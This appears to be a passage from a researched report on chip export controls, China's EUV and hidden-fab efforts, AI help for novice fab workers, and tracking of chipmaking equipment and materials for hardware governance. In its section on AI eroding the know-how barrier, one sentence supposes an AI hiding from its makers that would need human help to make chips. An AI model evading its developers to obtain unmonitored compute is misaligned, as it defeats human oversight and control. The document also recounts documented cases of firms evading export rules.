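Chinese companies have become more open about EUV lithography since then. In October 2026, a Huawei executive confirmed that China was developing its own EUV machine but gave no date, according to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). At a trade fair in Shanghai, the start-up Landau Flint showed a light source that produces more than 15 watts and runs for over 100 hours, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The start-up's staff expected mass production to take another three to five years.

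ASML has used 250-watt sources in volume production since 2018. If a resist needs the same dose and the rest of the machine is equally efficient, a 15-watt source takes

250 / 15 ≈ 17 times as long

to expose a wafer. Such a source can be useful for experiments, but it would make a very slow factory. Landau Flint has a more powerful model, but has only demonstrated that it works in principle. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, also finds China far behind. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines to free SMIC from its current limits before 2030.

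### Fabs under other names

In August 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), an American trade group, warned that Huawei was secretly building its own fabs. According to Mobile World Live, the SIA counted at least two existing plants and three under construction, and claimed that Huawei had registered them under other companies' names. This could have let Huawei buy American equipment despite the Entity List. Reuters' *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023) reports that the SIA estimated state support at $30 billion.

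The SIA had not planned a public announcement. Bloomberg obtained a presentation the SIA gave to its members, according to *Huawei accused of using affiliates to skirt US chip sanctions* (2023). The members include Intel, Samsung, TSMC and ASML. Such companies sell machines to Chinese fabs or compete with them for equipment and staff, so they were well placed to notice a new buyer.

Later evidence supports the main claim, though it comes from analysts rather than Huawei. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues describe fabs that work only for Huawei and employ its staff, and they believe Huawei owns and operates them. They estimate that Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. As of September 2025, however, SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips, so the hidden fabs do not explain the chips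 in Huawei's phones.

Huawei concealed who owned the fabs but apparently made little attempt to hide that someone was building them. A fab that had to escape inspectors altogether would be much harder to run. The EUV laboratory came closer to complete secrecy. Some recruits worked under false names, and Huawei kept its chip teams isolated from one another. Even so, people who knew about the prototype described it to reporters within a year of its completion.

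Aishengna, the scanner maker, also went largely unnoticed for three years. It has no website and has published nothing about its operations. After a source named the company, Reuters found its capital and its two state-owned shareholders in corporate records and learned that it shared an address with a Huawei-linked lithography firm.

### Did the controls fail, or did they impose a lasting lag?

The argument that the controls have failed is that China now makes the chips they were supposed to deny it. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023 and may make 1.5 million AI processors in 2026. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to buy Chinese chipmaking machines, which once had trouble finding customers. Hutcheson argues that restricting EUV forced Huawei to keep innovating while Western companies relaxed, and he expects Huawei to overtake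 them unless they speed up.

The best evidence for a lasting lag is how little computing power China's chipmaking effort yields. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping four years earlier. Huawei's 7 nm-class phone chip came out in 2023, five years after TSMC's first 7 nm chips. Three years later, SMIC's best process in mass production is still 7 nm-class. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's for the rest of the decade, and Huawei's processors to trail Nvidia's by three to four years. Chinese AI companies still train their models largely on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend processors but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

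Some of the lag would exist without controls, because TSMC and Nvidia had a long head start. The memory restrictions are the clearest case of a control reducing output. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates actual output at less than a third of that, and half of those processors use slower memory.

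The evidence for a lag therefore seems stronger than the evidence for outright failure, at least until 2030. Later forecasts depend on EUV and stacking, either of which could go much better or worse than expected.

Even with the lag, a state with China's current industry could produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in a year without the mandated check. A scheme would still work in that case only if it could tolerate leaks.

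### Money, people and years

China took about four years to get from Huawei's blacklisting in 2019 to the 7 nm-class phone chip of 2023. But it started with SMIC, a foundry with almost two decades of experience, and could buy most of the machines it needed. China's EUV programme was about six years old when Reuters described its prototype. If the programme produces working chips between 2028 and 2030, it will have taken nine to eleven years. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, but it had no earlier proof that the technology could work.

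The EUV project involves thousands of engineers in companies and research institutes across China. About 100 recent graduates work only on taking apart lithography machines, figuring out how the parts function and putting them back together. A camera above each desk records the work.

Nobody has published a reliable total cost. Known costs include an SIA estimate of $30 billion in state support for Huawei's fabs, tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools at SMIC and CXMT, and $1 billion in registered capital for Aishengna alone. China also had enough domestic demand for chips that were slower and more expensive than foreign ones, so SMIC had paying customers for years while it gained experience. A smaller state with the same budget would have to find such customers abroad.

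## The know-how a new fab lacks, and whether AI supplies it

A new fab with good machines can still produce wafers full of dead chips because its staff have not yet learned to run the machines together. Much of what they lack is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by doing and written instructions do not fully convey. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the social scientists MacKenzie and Spinardi compare it to riding a bicycle, which few people could teach with a list of instructions. They define its opposite, explicit knowledge, as information that people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

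### Why a recipe is not enough

Chip engineers call a machine's settings for one step a "recipe". A plasma etcher, which cuts patterns with an electrically charged gas, has many settings that affect each other. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) evaluates an etching recipe on six measures at once, including the cut's depth, speed, width at the top and how much its walls bow. A change that improves one measure can easily worsen another.

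The settings also don't fully determine the result. In *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026), researchers etched wafers in lots of ten without cleaning the chamber in between. Each wafer had the same target, but the results drifted as the chamber changed with use. The researchers tracked the drift by recording the light from the plasma and measuring the etch depth at 89 points on each wafer. A stolen recipe would include the settings, but not the state of the chamber or an engineer's sense of when to clean it.

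A fab improves its yield by running wafers, finding out which dies fail, tracing the failures to a step and changing that step. Suppose it starts with one fatal defect per square centimetre and each round of changes removes a third of the defects. After six rounds the density is

(2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09 per cm²,

and the yield of an 8 cm² AI processor has risen from one in 3,000 to about half. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so six rounds in a row would take a year and a half. Real fabs save time by running many batches at once and testing short groups of steps separately. A simple process is much quicker to learn, since a full run of Zeloof's first chip took only 12 hours.

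### Copying a working fab

Even Intel, which had its own documents and experts, had trouble moving a process from one of its factories to another. According to McDonald's *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method*, early generations of chips had few enough variables that engineers could easily track down a problem. This became harder with the one-micron generation. Gasser's *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (1998) found that engineers' uncontrolled changes to that process could limit output during the move.

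Intel's answer was a policy called Copy Exactly!, which Intel (1998) describes as copying the development plant's process steps, equipment, suppliers, plumbing, cleanroom and training methods. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel chief adds paint, tiles and air conditioning to the list. Many of his engineers disliked the policy because they wanted to tune their own machines. When people at a meeting asked whether they could vote on it, he made clear that he would overrule them.

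Copying everything about a working fab lets a company reproduce a good result without knowing exactly what caused it. A clandestine operator could rarely do this, because it requires access to a working fab and identical machines from the same suppliers. But someone who wants a few hundred controllers could tolerate a much worse start than Intel, which needed high output quickly.

TSMC also had to send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local staff at its first Arizona plant. In July 2023 it postponed production there from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. TSMC had the money, the machines and a process that already worked in Taiwan, so its difficulties are good evidence that these are not enough without experienced workers.

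### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany tried to catch up with foreign chipmakers using stolen designs and a large budget. In 1986 its leaders ordered a research centre in Dresden to develop a one-megabit memory chip with the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, according to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*. The centre presented the chip, the U61000, to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, on 12 September 1988.

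The DDR Museum in Berlin reports that East Germany spent billions on research and resorted to industrial espionage. Microelectronics took about 7% of the country's industrial investment from 1986 to 1990, according to the encyclopedia article *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*. Yet the Dresden centre made its one-megabit chip only in small quantities, and each one would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart. Toshiba had been mass-producing one-megabit chips for two years and was already developing a four-megabit chip.

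The cost gives a rough limit on how bad the yield was. If a processed wafer had cost the same in Dresden as at Toshiba, a hundredfold difference in the cost of a working chip would mean a yield 100 times lower, or

ln(100) ≈ 4.6

more fatal defects on each die. Dresden's wafers probably cost more, partly because it made so few, so the real difference in yield was likely smaller.

*Hors de vue*, a study of East German industrial espionage, describes an agent named Ronneberger who obtained restricted chip designs from Toshiba, but concludes that his successes did nothing to narrow the gap with the West. This fits the idea that having a chip's design does not give a manufacturer the skill to make it. But Western export rules also kept chipmaking machines out of East Germany, and the planned economy was inefficient, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from missing know-how.

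For a mandated check, the number of transistors matters more than the price. A one-megabit memory chip has more than a million transistors, over 400 times as many as an Intel 4004. Memory is easier to make than a processor of the same size because it has a repeating pattern and spare cells. Even so, an embargoed country of about 16 million people made chips this complex in the 1980s. It lacked the know-how and tools to compete with Toshiba, but a state that only wanted some unregulated controllers would not need to.

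Chinese companies have hired experienced people as well as studied foreign designs. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC who later worked for Samsung, became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017, several years before it made its first 7 nm-class chips. People like him, or the former ASML engineers on China's EUV project, remember what went wrong elsewhere and how someone fixed it, knowledge that a stolen layout does not contain. SMIC also had most of the kinds of foreign machines that East Germany could not buy, so its better results do not prove that hiring made the difference.

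### Can chipmaking skill be lost?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that a skill can disappear when the people who have it die or retire without training successors. Anyone who wanted to build nuclear weapons again would then have to reinvent part of the work.

Their best evidence is how long it took to copy the first atomic bomb. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet programme had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it still needed four years, slightly longer than the American programme had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Iraq later bought much of its equipment and still needed time to learn to operate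 it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was itself a massive effort. They also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that their computer programs, some with a million lines of code, did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers were left in the United States.

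The argument only partly applies to chips. Hundreds of thousands of people make chips every day and train their successors, so the skill is in no danger of dying out. Chip engineers also change employers and countries far more freely than weapons designers do. And they get much better feedback, because one wafer gives them hundreds of dies to test.

Old techniques can still be lost, as Zeloof's unfinished attempt to make a 1950s photoresist suggests. But he learned much of his chipmaking from old publications, so a patient person may need only time to recover a lost skill.

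MacKenzie and Spinardi's main caveat is that nothing they found rules out people building a crude bomb fairly quickly if they are willing to take short cuts. This caveat matters more for unregulated chips. A crude chip is useful too, since a slow processor made with a decades-old process can still control a pump.

### Engineers against algorithms

Before language models became widely used in engineering, Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, tested how well algorithms could find recipes without an engineer. In a study published in Nature in 2023, its researchers built a simulated plasma etcher and had people and algorithms compete to reach a target result at the lowest cost. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment.

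Human engineers did better at the start, and the algorithms spent less near the end, when the remaining errors were small, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Virtual Process Game To Benchmark Performance of Humans And Computers*. Slides from Lam Research give these costs for reaching the target:

| Who searched for the recipe | Cost |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | $739,000 |
| Experienced engineer alone | $105,000 |
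| Experienced engineer first, then algorithm | $52,000 |

The total cost depends on when the engineer hands over to the algorithm. It falls as the engineer collects more data, reaches a minimum, and then rises because the engineer is doing work that the algorithm could do more cheaply.

The algorithm halved the engineer's cost when the two worked together, but it cost seven times as much as the engineer when it worked alone. It was therefore most useful to a company that already had the know-how. *Human–Machine Collaboration for Improving Semiconductor Process Development*, a talk abstract about the study, explains that algorithms struggle because experiments are expensive and data are scarce.

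The study covered a single step, and Gottscho concedes in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development* that the simulation is not precisely predictive. The algorithms also started with no information about etching, whereas a language model has at least been trained on the textbooks, so the 2023 result is a poor guide to what newer systems can do.

### Language models choose the settings

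Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, gave OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 a simpler job on a simulated machine at Argonne National Laboratory. Atomic layer deposition builds a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each reaction stops by itself once the surface is full, and the agent had to find exposure times long enough for this to happen without wasting time. The film grown in one cycle, as a fraction of a full layer, is

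(1 − e⁻ᵃ)(1 − e⁻ᵇ) / (1 − e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾)

where a and b are the two exposure times, each multiplied by the speed of its reaction. In one of the faster processes, an exposure of 0.2 seconds to each gas gives a = 1 and b = 0.8, which fills only 42% of a layer. Starting from there, the GPT-5 agent reached 97% after an average of 11 experiments.

The agents reported success in 199 of 200 runs, but some of these successes were doubtful. In a slower process with the same starting times, the films averaged 92% of a full layer with o3 and 86% with GPT-5. When the agents started from two seconds, both reached 99%. Evidently they could stop too early without noticing, a mistake an experienced engineer should catch. They also had only two settings to choose, far fewer than in an etching recipe.

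Other methods reduce the number of experiments. Yanguas-Gil and Elam (2025), in *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition*, trained a neural network on simulated films inside deep, narrow holes. The network predicted the exposure time for a complete coating to within 10%, using only two incomplete coatings.

In lithography, *VPEvolve* (2026) uses a language model to develop recipes for correcting masks. Light distorts small shapes, so engineers change the mask to compensate. The model gets process manuals, tools for examining the layout and ten runs of a commercial correction program per case. It can do some of the engineer's work, but someone still has to supply the manuals and the program.

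Data from real fabs are also hard to get. *SemiFA* (2026), which describes AI agents that write reports on chip failures, notes that fabs keep their data secret and that interpreting their machines' messages takes specialised knowledge. A new fab has no records of its own, and another company's records would describe different machines.

### Novices in a cleanroom

*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, Harvard, 2025) tested AI guidance on beginners in a cleanroom. The system, APEX, uses a mixed-reality headset that films the wearer's work and displays instructions over their view. One AI model describes the scene, another identifies the current step, and a third checks for mistakes and explains what to do next. The instructions draw on recordings of experts doing the same tasks.

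The researchers compared experts, beginners with APEX and beginners with only an operating manual on three tasks:

- **Etching:** Beginners with the manual often failed to finish or did steps in the wrong order. Those with APEX worked about as fast as experts in their first session.
- **Coating a wafer:** Beginners with APEX got the film thickness within the target range on their first attempt. Those with the manual produced broken films or missed the range by a wide margin.
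- **Lithography:** Beginners with APEX printed clean patterns like the experts', while the others failed or printed distorted ones.

This is direct evidence that AI can pass on some tacit knowledge. But Lin and colleagues do not say how many beginners took part, and nobody in the test made a working transistor. A beginner with only a manual is also a weak comparison, since new cleanroom users normally learn from a person. The method also needs an expert in a working laboratory to make the recordings, so a clandestine fab would have to hire such an expert or steal the recordings.

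Making a chip requires many steps in a row, so small differences in reliability add up. APEX recognised four kinds of etching mistake with an average accuracy of 96%. Suppose a beginner makes a fatal mistake in 5% of steps, and the system catches and prevents 96% of these. The error rate drops to 0.2%. For the 66 steps of Zeloof's first chip, the chance of finishing without a fatal mistake is

0.95⁶⁶ ≈ 3% without help and 0.998⁶⁶ ≈ 88% with it.

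For a process with 400 steps, the chance of success is about one in a billion without help and 45% with it. The calculation is optimistic because APEX was checking for known, visible mistakes, such as a wrong power setting. It would be less likely to catch a slow, invisible drift in the chamber.

### A larger trial in biology

The largest trial of AI help for beginners in a laboratory was in biology, so it is only an analogy for chip fabrication. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps for making a virus. Half could use leading language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

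In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without AI. There were only four successes in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further through most procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

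The Harvard system showed users an expert's movements, which YouTube also does well, and it could detect their mistakes. This may explain why its users did so much better, although their tasks were also much shorter. Hong's volunteers had to choose their own methods and materials over many weeks, as the founders of a new fab would, but they worked in a fully equipped laboratory, which the founders would first have to build. Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them are both improving.

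### How quickly could the barrier erode?

Those who expect AI to erode this barrier quickly can point out that companies had little reason to record tacit knowledge when nobody could use the recordings, and that AI makes them useful. Once a fab has filmed its best technicians and logged every setting, it can copy the files to any number of places. Old processes are also well documented, and a model trained on the literature can suggest likely causes of a fault to someone who has never seen that fault before. A team that needed fewer specialists would be easier to assemble and would have fewer members who might reveal the project.

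The main argument against AI rapidly eroding the know-how barrier is that good advice cannot replace a missing machine or measurement. A model cannot diagnose why a trench is too shallow if nobody has measured the trench, and knowledge of optics does not replace an EUV scanner. Lin and colleagues also consider robots incapable of the long, delicate work that people do in a cleanroom. Commercial fabs already move their wafers automatically, but people still install and repair the machines. An AI hiding from its makers would need human help or much better robots.

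AI also cannot move wafers through the fab much faster. In the earlier example, a fab that removed a third of its defects in each three-month round needed 18 months to reach a yield of about 50%. If AI helped it remove two-thirds each round, its yield would reach 41% after two rounds and 74% after three. That would save nine months to a year, but the fab would still have to make and measure every batch.

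AI seems less likely to quickly erode the know-how barrier for advanced AI processors than for simple chips, because advanced fabs need scarce machines and each round of trial and error takes months. Simple chips have public recipes and cheap tools, and a builder can try again the next day, so AI might turn a project that took Zeloof years into one that takes months.

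## Tracking equipment, spare parts and materials

Even a fab with very good advice needs machines, parts to keep them running and a supply of materials. The export controls on China are a useful guide to whether a regulator could know who can make chips without the mandated check.

### New machines

Five companies make 80% to 85% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The five are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML has about 83% of the lithography market.

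New machines are easy to count. ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, each with a serial number and a known buyer. Its engineers assemble and adjust a scanner at the customer's factory, so the company knows where the machine was first used. High prices also make purchases conspicuous. SMIC paid Applied Materials about $1.4 billion for 180 machines between 2016 and 2020, an average of $7.8 million each. Immersion DUV scanners cost tens of millions of dollars.

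Some proposals for AI treaties rely on tracking equipment and materials. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest searching customs records for unexplained movements of critical equipment and raw materials. They base this on Blue Lantern, an American programme in which officials check the buyers of exported weapons before and after delivery. They concede that a country could evade customs tracking by making its own chips or using older ones.

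The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would restrict chipmaking machines more tightly than chips. An AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, whereas a country that joined the treaty, built a chip industry and then left would still have its factories.

### Which machines need a licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send more than three dozen kinds of machine used to make advanced chips to anyone in China. An American company also needs a licence to send even an ordinary machine to a buyer on the Entity List, which names restricted customers.

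The Netherlands and Japan have their own lists. The table shows the rules in early December 2026. ChinaTalk's newsletter analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, published earlier that year, found no substantive update to the American rules since December 2024.

| Country | Machines that need a licence for any buyer in China | Other machines for listed Chinese companies | Servicing in advanced Chinese fabs |
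|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than three dozen kinds | Licence needed | Barred without a licence |
| Netherlands | EUV and immersion DUV scanners, some deposition and inspection machines | Some restrictions | Allowed |
| Japan | 23 kinds, since July 2023 | Some restrictions | Allowed |

The strictness of a licence requirement depends on how the government applies it. The Dutch government restricted ASML's three best immersion DUV models in late 2023. Chinese orders for two of these, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, then dropped to zero. The United States required a licence for the older NXT:1980i only for certain advanced fabs, and Chinese orders for that model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The Dutch government took over licensing of this model in September 2024, but ASML has continued to sell it in China.

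The many machines useful for both old and advanced chips are a larger gap. Most Chinese companies can buy them without a licence, and a buyer could pass them on to a restricted fab. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but in November it suspended the rule for a year under a trade truce with China. The House Select Committee points out that Chinese companies can also help each other without shared ownership.

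### What China bought

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. This was 66% more than in 2022 and made up 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue. China bought 70% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024, up from 26% in 2022, and 59% of all its lithography machines, up from 29%. It accounted for only 36% of sales by value in 2024 because it could not buy EUV machines.

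The committee also counted sales to Chinese companies that were on an American restricted list at the time. The three American toolmakers' sales to these companies fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled, to $4.2 billion.

The committee wants stricter controls, but the toolmakers supplied the figures and had a chance to comment on its findings. The committee does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law, and some of the lists it counts restrict investment rather than exports. The figures are therefore good evidence of how much the rules allow, but they do not measure smuggling.

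BIS itself approved many sales to restricted companies. Between 2021 and 2024, two toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were still pending or had been returned without a decision. The approved machines were probably for making older kinds of chip.

The US government is also slow to add new companies to the lists. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that the government restricted only later rose by about $2 billion.

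### Applied Materials and the Korean route

The best-documented enforcement case involves ion implanters, the machines that dope silicon. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how the American company sent them to SMIC without the required licences.

Applied Materials used to build the main parts of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and ship them directly to China. In September 2020, BIS told the company that it needed a licence to send SMIC many kinds of equipment, including implanters. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December. Applied Materials applied for licences, but it also started sending partly built machines and the remaining components to its subsidiary in South Korea, which completed and tested the machines and then shipped them to SMIC.

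The company made 54 such shipments between March 2021 and June 2022. BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments, bringing the total value to about $126 million. Applied Materials feared that SMIC would switch to foreign competitors while the licences were pending. It stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC stopped buying from it altogether.

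Applied Materials' trade specialists believed that enough work in South Korea would make the implanters foreign products. They relied on a test called "substantial transformation," which comes from customs law and is not in the export rules. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, and employees overrode the block when a shipment met the criteria on their checklist.

Applied Materials told investors that federal prosecutors subpoenaed it in 2022 about shipments to China. BIS announced a settlement on 11 February 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). That was nearly five years after the first shipment and about three and a half years after the last attempt.

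The company admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, which BIS said was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed. BIS also said that the employees and executives responsible had left the company. Applied Materials must complete two audits of its export controls, and BIS can impose a three-year export ban if the company fails to pay or to complete the audits on time. The ban is a much bigger threat than the fine, because the company earned about 90% of its revenue abroad and the fine equaled only about two years of implanter sales to SMIC.

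Investigators used the company's emails and shipping papers to reconstruct what it had sent, but by then SMIC had the machines. An equipment register would also reveal shipments too late unless someone checked them before they left.

In an older case, the US Justice Department announced charges in April 2024 against two Chinese nationals over an alleged plan to get a single wafer-cutting machine from a Californian manufacturer to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Prosecutors say the plan used another company as the apparent buyer and ran from 2015 to 2018, ending about six years before the charges were announced.

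### Parts and service

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at customers' fabs full-time to adjust machines and replace worn parts, according to ChinaTalk. Some experts it cites think China's advanced machines would stop working within a year without this help.

ChinaTalk doubts the effect would be so drastic. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and Chinese companies could hire them if ASML and Tokyo Electron had to leave. Parts would be harder to replace. For example, a DUV scanner needs a special laser, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many other parts.

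The precision optics are probably the hardest parts to replace. Zeiss is ASML's sole source of lenses and mirrors, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if it lost Zeiss as a supplier for a long time. A government that controlled only these optics would still have considerable influence over who could build or repair an advanced scanner.

Loss of service limits large fabs much more than small ones. Suppose the replaceable core of a scanner's laser lasts for 30 billion pulses and fires 6,000 times a second. It then lasts

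30 billion / 6,000 = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days of continuous firing.

A busy fab that fires the laser half the time would need a new core every four months. Someone who printed one wafer a day, with 40 layers at 15 seconds each, would need one after about 23 years. Other parts would fail sooner, since seals and electronics age even when a machine is idle. But a lack of parts would stop mass production long before it stopped someone from making a few chips.

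### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would extend American control to servicing, even when the machine and its maker are foreign. Members of Congress introduced it on 2 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) covers parts as well as complete machines, since it applies to chipmaking equipment "and components therefor." Its Senate sponsors want to close "servicing and entity-specific loopholes," according to Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026).

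The bill as introduced would ban DUV exports to China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. After that, Washington would apply its own through the foreign direct product rule. The United States uses that rule to claim control over goods made abroad with American technology, and ASML's Dutch-built scanners contain some.

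Congress has since weakened the bill's servicing provision. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would now require foreign toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines, rather than ban them from doing so. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

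The Netherlands opposes the bill, with support from Germany, France and three other EU countries, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that European controls work and there is "no leakage." He may be right about illegal exports, but most of the sales that worry Congress are legal.

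### Switching a machine off from a distance

Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML can remotely shut down the EUV machines it has sold to TSMC. American officials had asked what would happen to the machines if China invaded Taiwan, and ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could disable them. ASML has not published how the shutdown works, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would work on a machine disconnected from the network.

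The reported shutdown applies only to EUV machines, so it would not affect the DUV scanners that make China's advanced chips. But future scanners could be designed to need regular permission to keep running, like the GPU that Tegmark and Omohundro describe. A regulator could then withhold permission from a fab that made processors without the mandated check. Governments might be reluctant to buy such scanners, since whoever controlled the permission could shut down their chip industry in a trade dispute.

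The House Select Committee recommends a less drastic measure, location tracking for any machines that toolmakers may still sell to China. Some Japanese manufacturers of computer-controlled metalworking machines already fit a sensor that locks the machine if someone moves it. The owner then has to ask the manufacturer to unlock it. A similar lock on chipmaking machines would make it harder to divert them to an undeclared fab, but toolmakers would have to install it before the sale.

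### Photoresist, blank wafers and gases

A few companies also dominate the supply of materials. Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu make most of the world's advanced photoresist. Five companies make most blank wafers: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea. The industry association SEMI counted 12.3 billion square inches of wafers shipped in 2024, worth $11.5 billion. That is about 94 cents per square inch, or roughly $100 for a 300 mm wafer.

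Export controls cover photoresists for the finest patterns, but most blank wafers and ordinary resists need no special licence. The House Select Committee wants to extend the controls to consumables for chips at 40 nm and below. Such a rule would not cover the materials for older processes, which are good enough for making simple controllers.

The quantities explain why materials are a better way to find a large fab than a small one. Suppose each layer on a 300 mm wafer takes 2 millilitres of photoresist. A plant that processes 40,000 wafers a month with 40 layers each would use

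40,000 × 40 × 2 ml = 3,200 litres a month.

A supplier could hardly overlook a customer of that size. But one US gallon (3.8 litres) would be enough for about 47 such wafers, which would have room for more than 300,000 controller dies of 0.1 cm² each. Suppliers' reluctance to sell photoresist to individuals, which frustrated Zeloof, may therefore be more useful against small users than any search for unusual orders.

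Purchases of blank wafers are even harder to use as a warning sign. Worldwide shipments in 2024 had the same total area as about 112 million 300 mm wafers. A hidden fab that used 1,000 a month would account for about one in 9,000, and it could buy them from a distributor or from a fab with wafers to spare.

Specialty gases are more promising to track because some are toxic or explosive and need special cylinders and trained handlers. Linde and Air Liquide are among the few large suppliers. Hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning, is also on an international control list because it can be used to make chemical weapons. But other industries use it in large quantities, so a purchase is weak evidence of a fab.

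Restricting materials also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride, some photoresists and a third chemical to South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running by using their stocks and finding other suppliers. In 2022, the war in Ukraine stopped production at two companies that had supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in DUV lasers. Chipmakers coped by using stocks, recycling neon and turning to other suppliers. Even a large fab could therefore keep running through a sudden cut-off if it had prepared for one.

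### Second-hand machines

Toolmakers handle part of the second-hand trade themselves. Of the 418 machines ASML sold in 2024, 38 were used. Applied Materials' Korean subsidiary mainly refurbished implanters before it began completing machines for SMIC. Independent dealers such as South Korea's SurplusGLOBAL buy machines from fabs that are closing or modernising, and others are sold through auctions and online marketplaces. Prices range from tens of thousands of dollars for an old stepper sold without support to several million for a refurbished scanner.

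Export rules generally apply to used machines as well as new ones. American rules also continue to apply to an American-made machine after its first sale, so a Korean dealer may need a US government licence to send one to China. But the authorities may not learn of the sale unless the dealer applies for the licence or a customs officer recognises the machine. A resale within one country normally needs no export licence, and no public register lists the owners of chipmaking machines.

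There are thousands of older machines. SEMI puts the world's capacity for 200 mm wafers at more than 7 million a month. Suppose each wafer has 25 printed layers, and each lithography machine prints 105 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time. The fabs then need

7,000,000 × 25 / (105 × 720 × 0.70) ≈ 3,300 lithography machines,

as well as many more for etching, deposition and other steps. The estimate leaves out machines in storage and in university laboratories.

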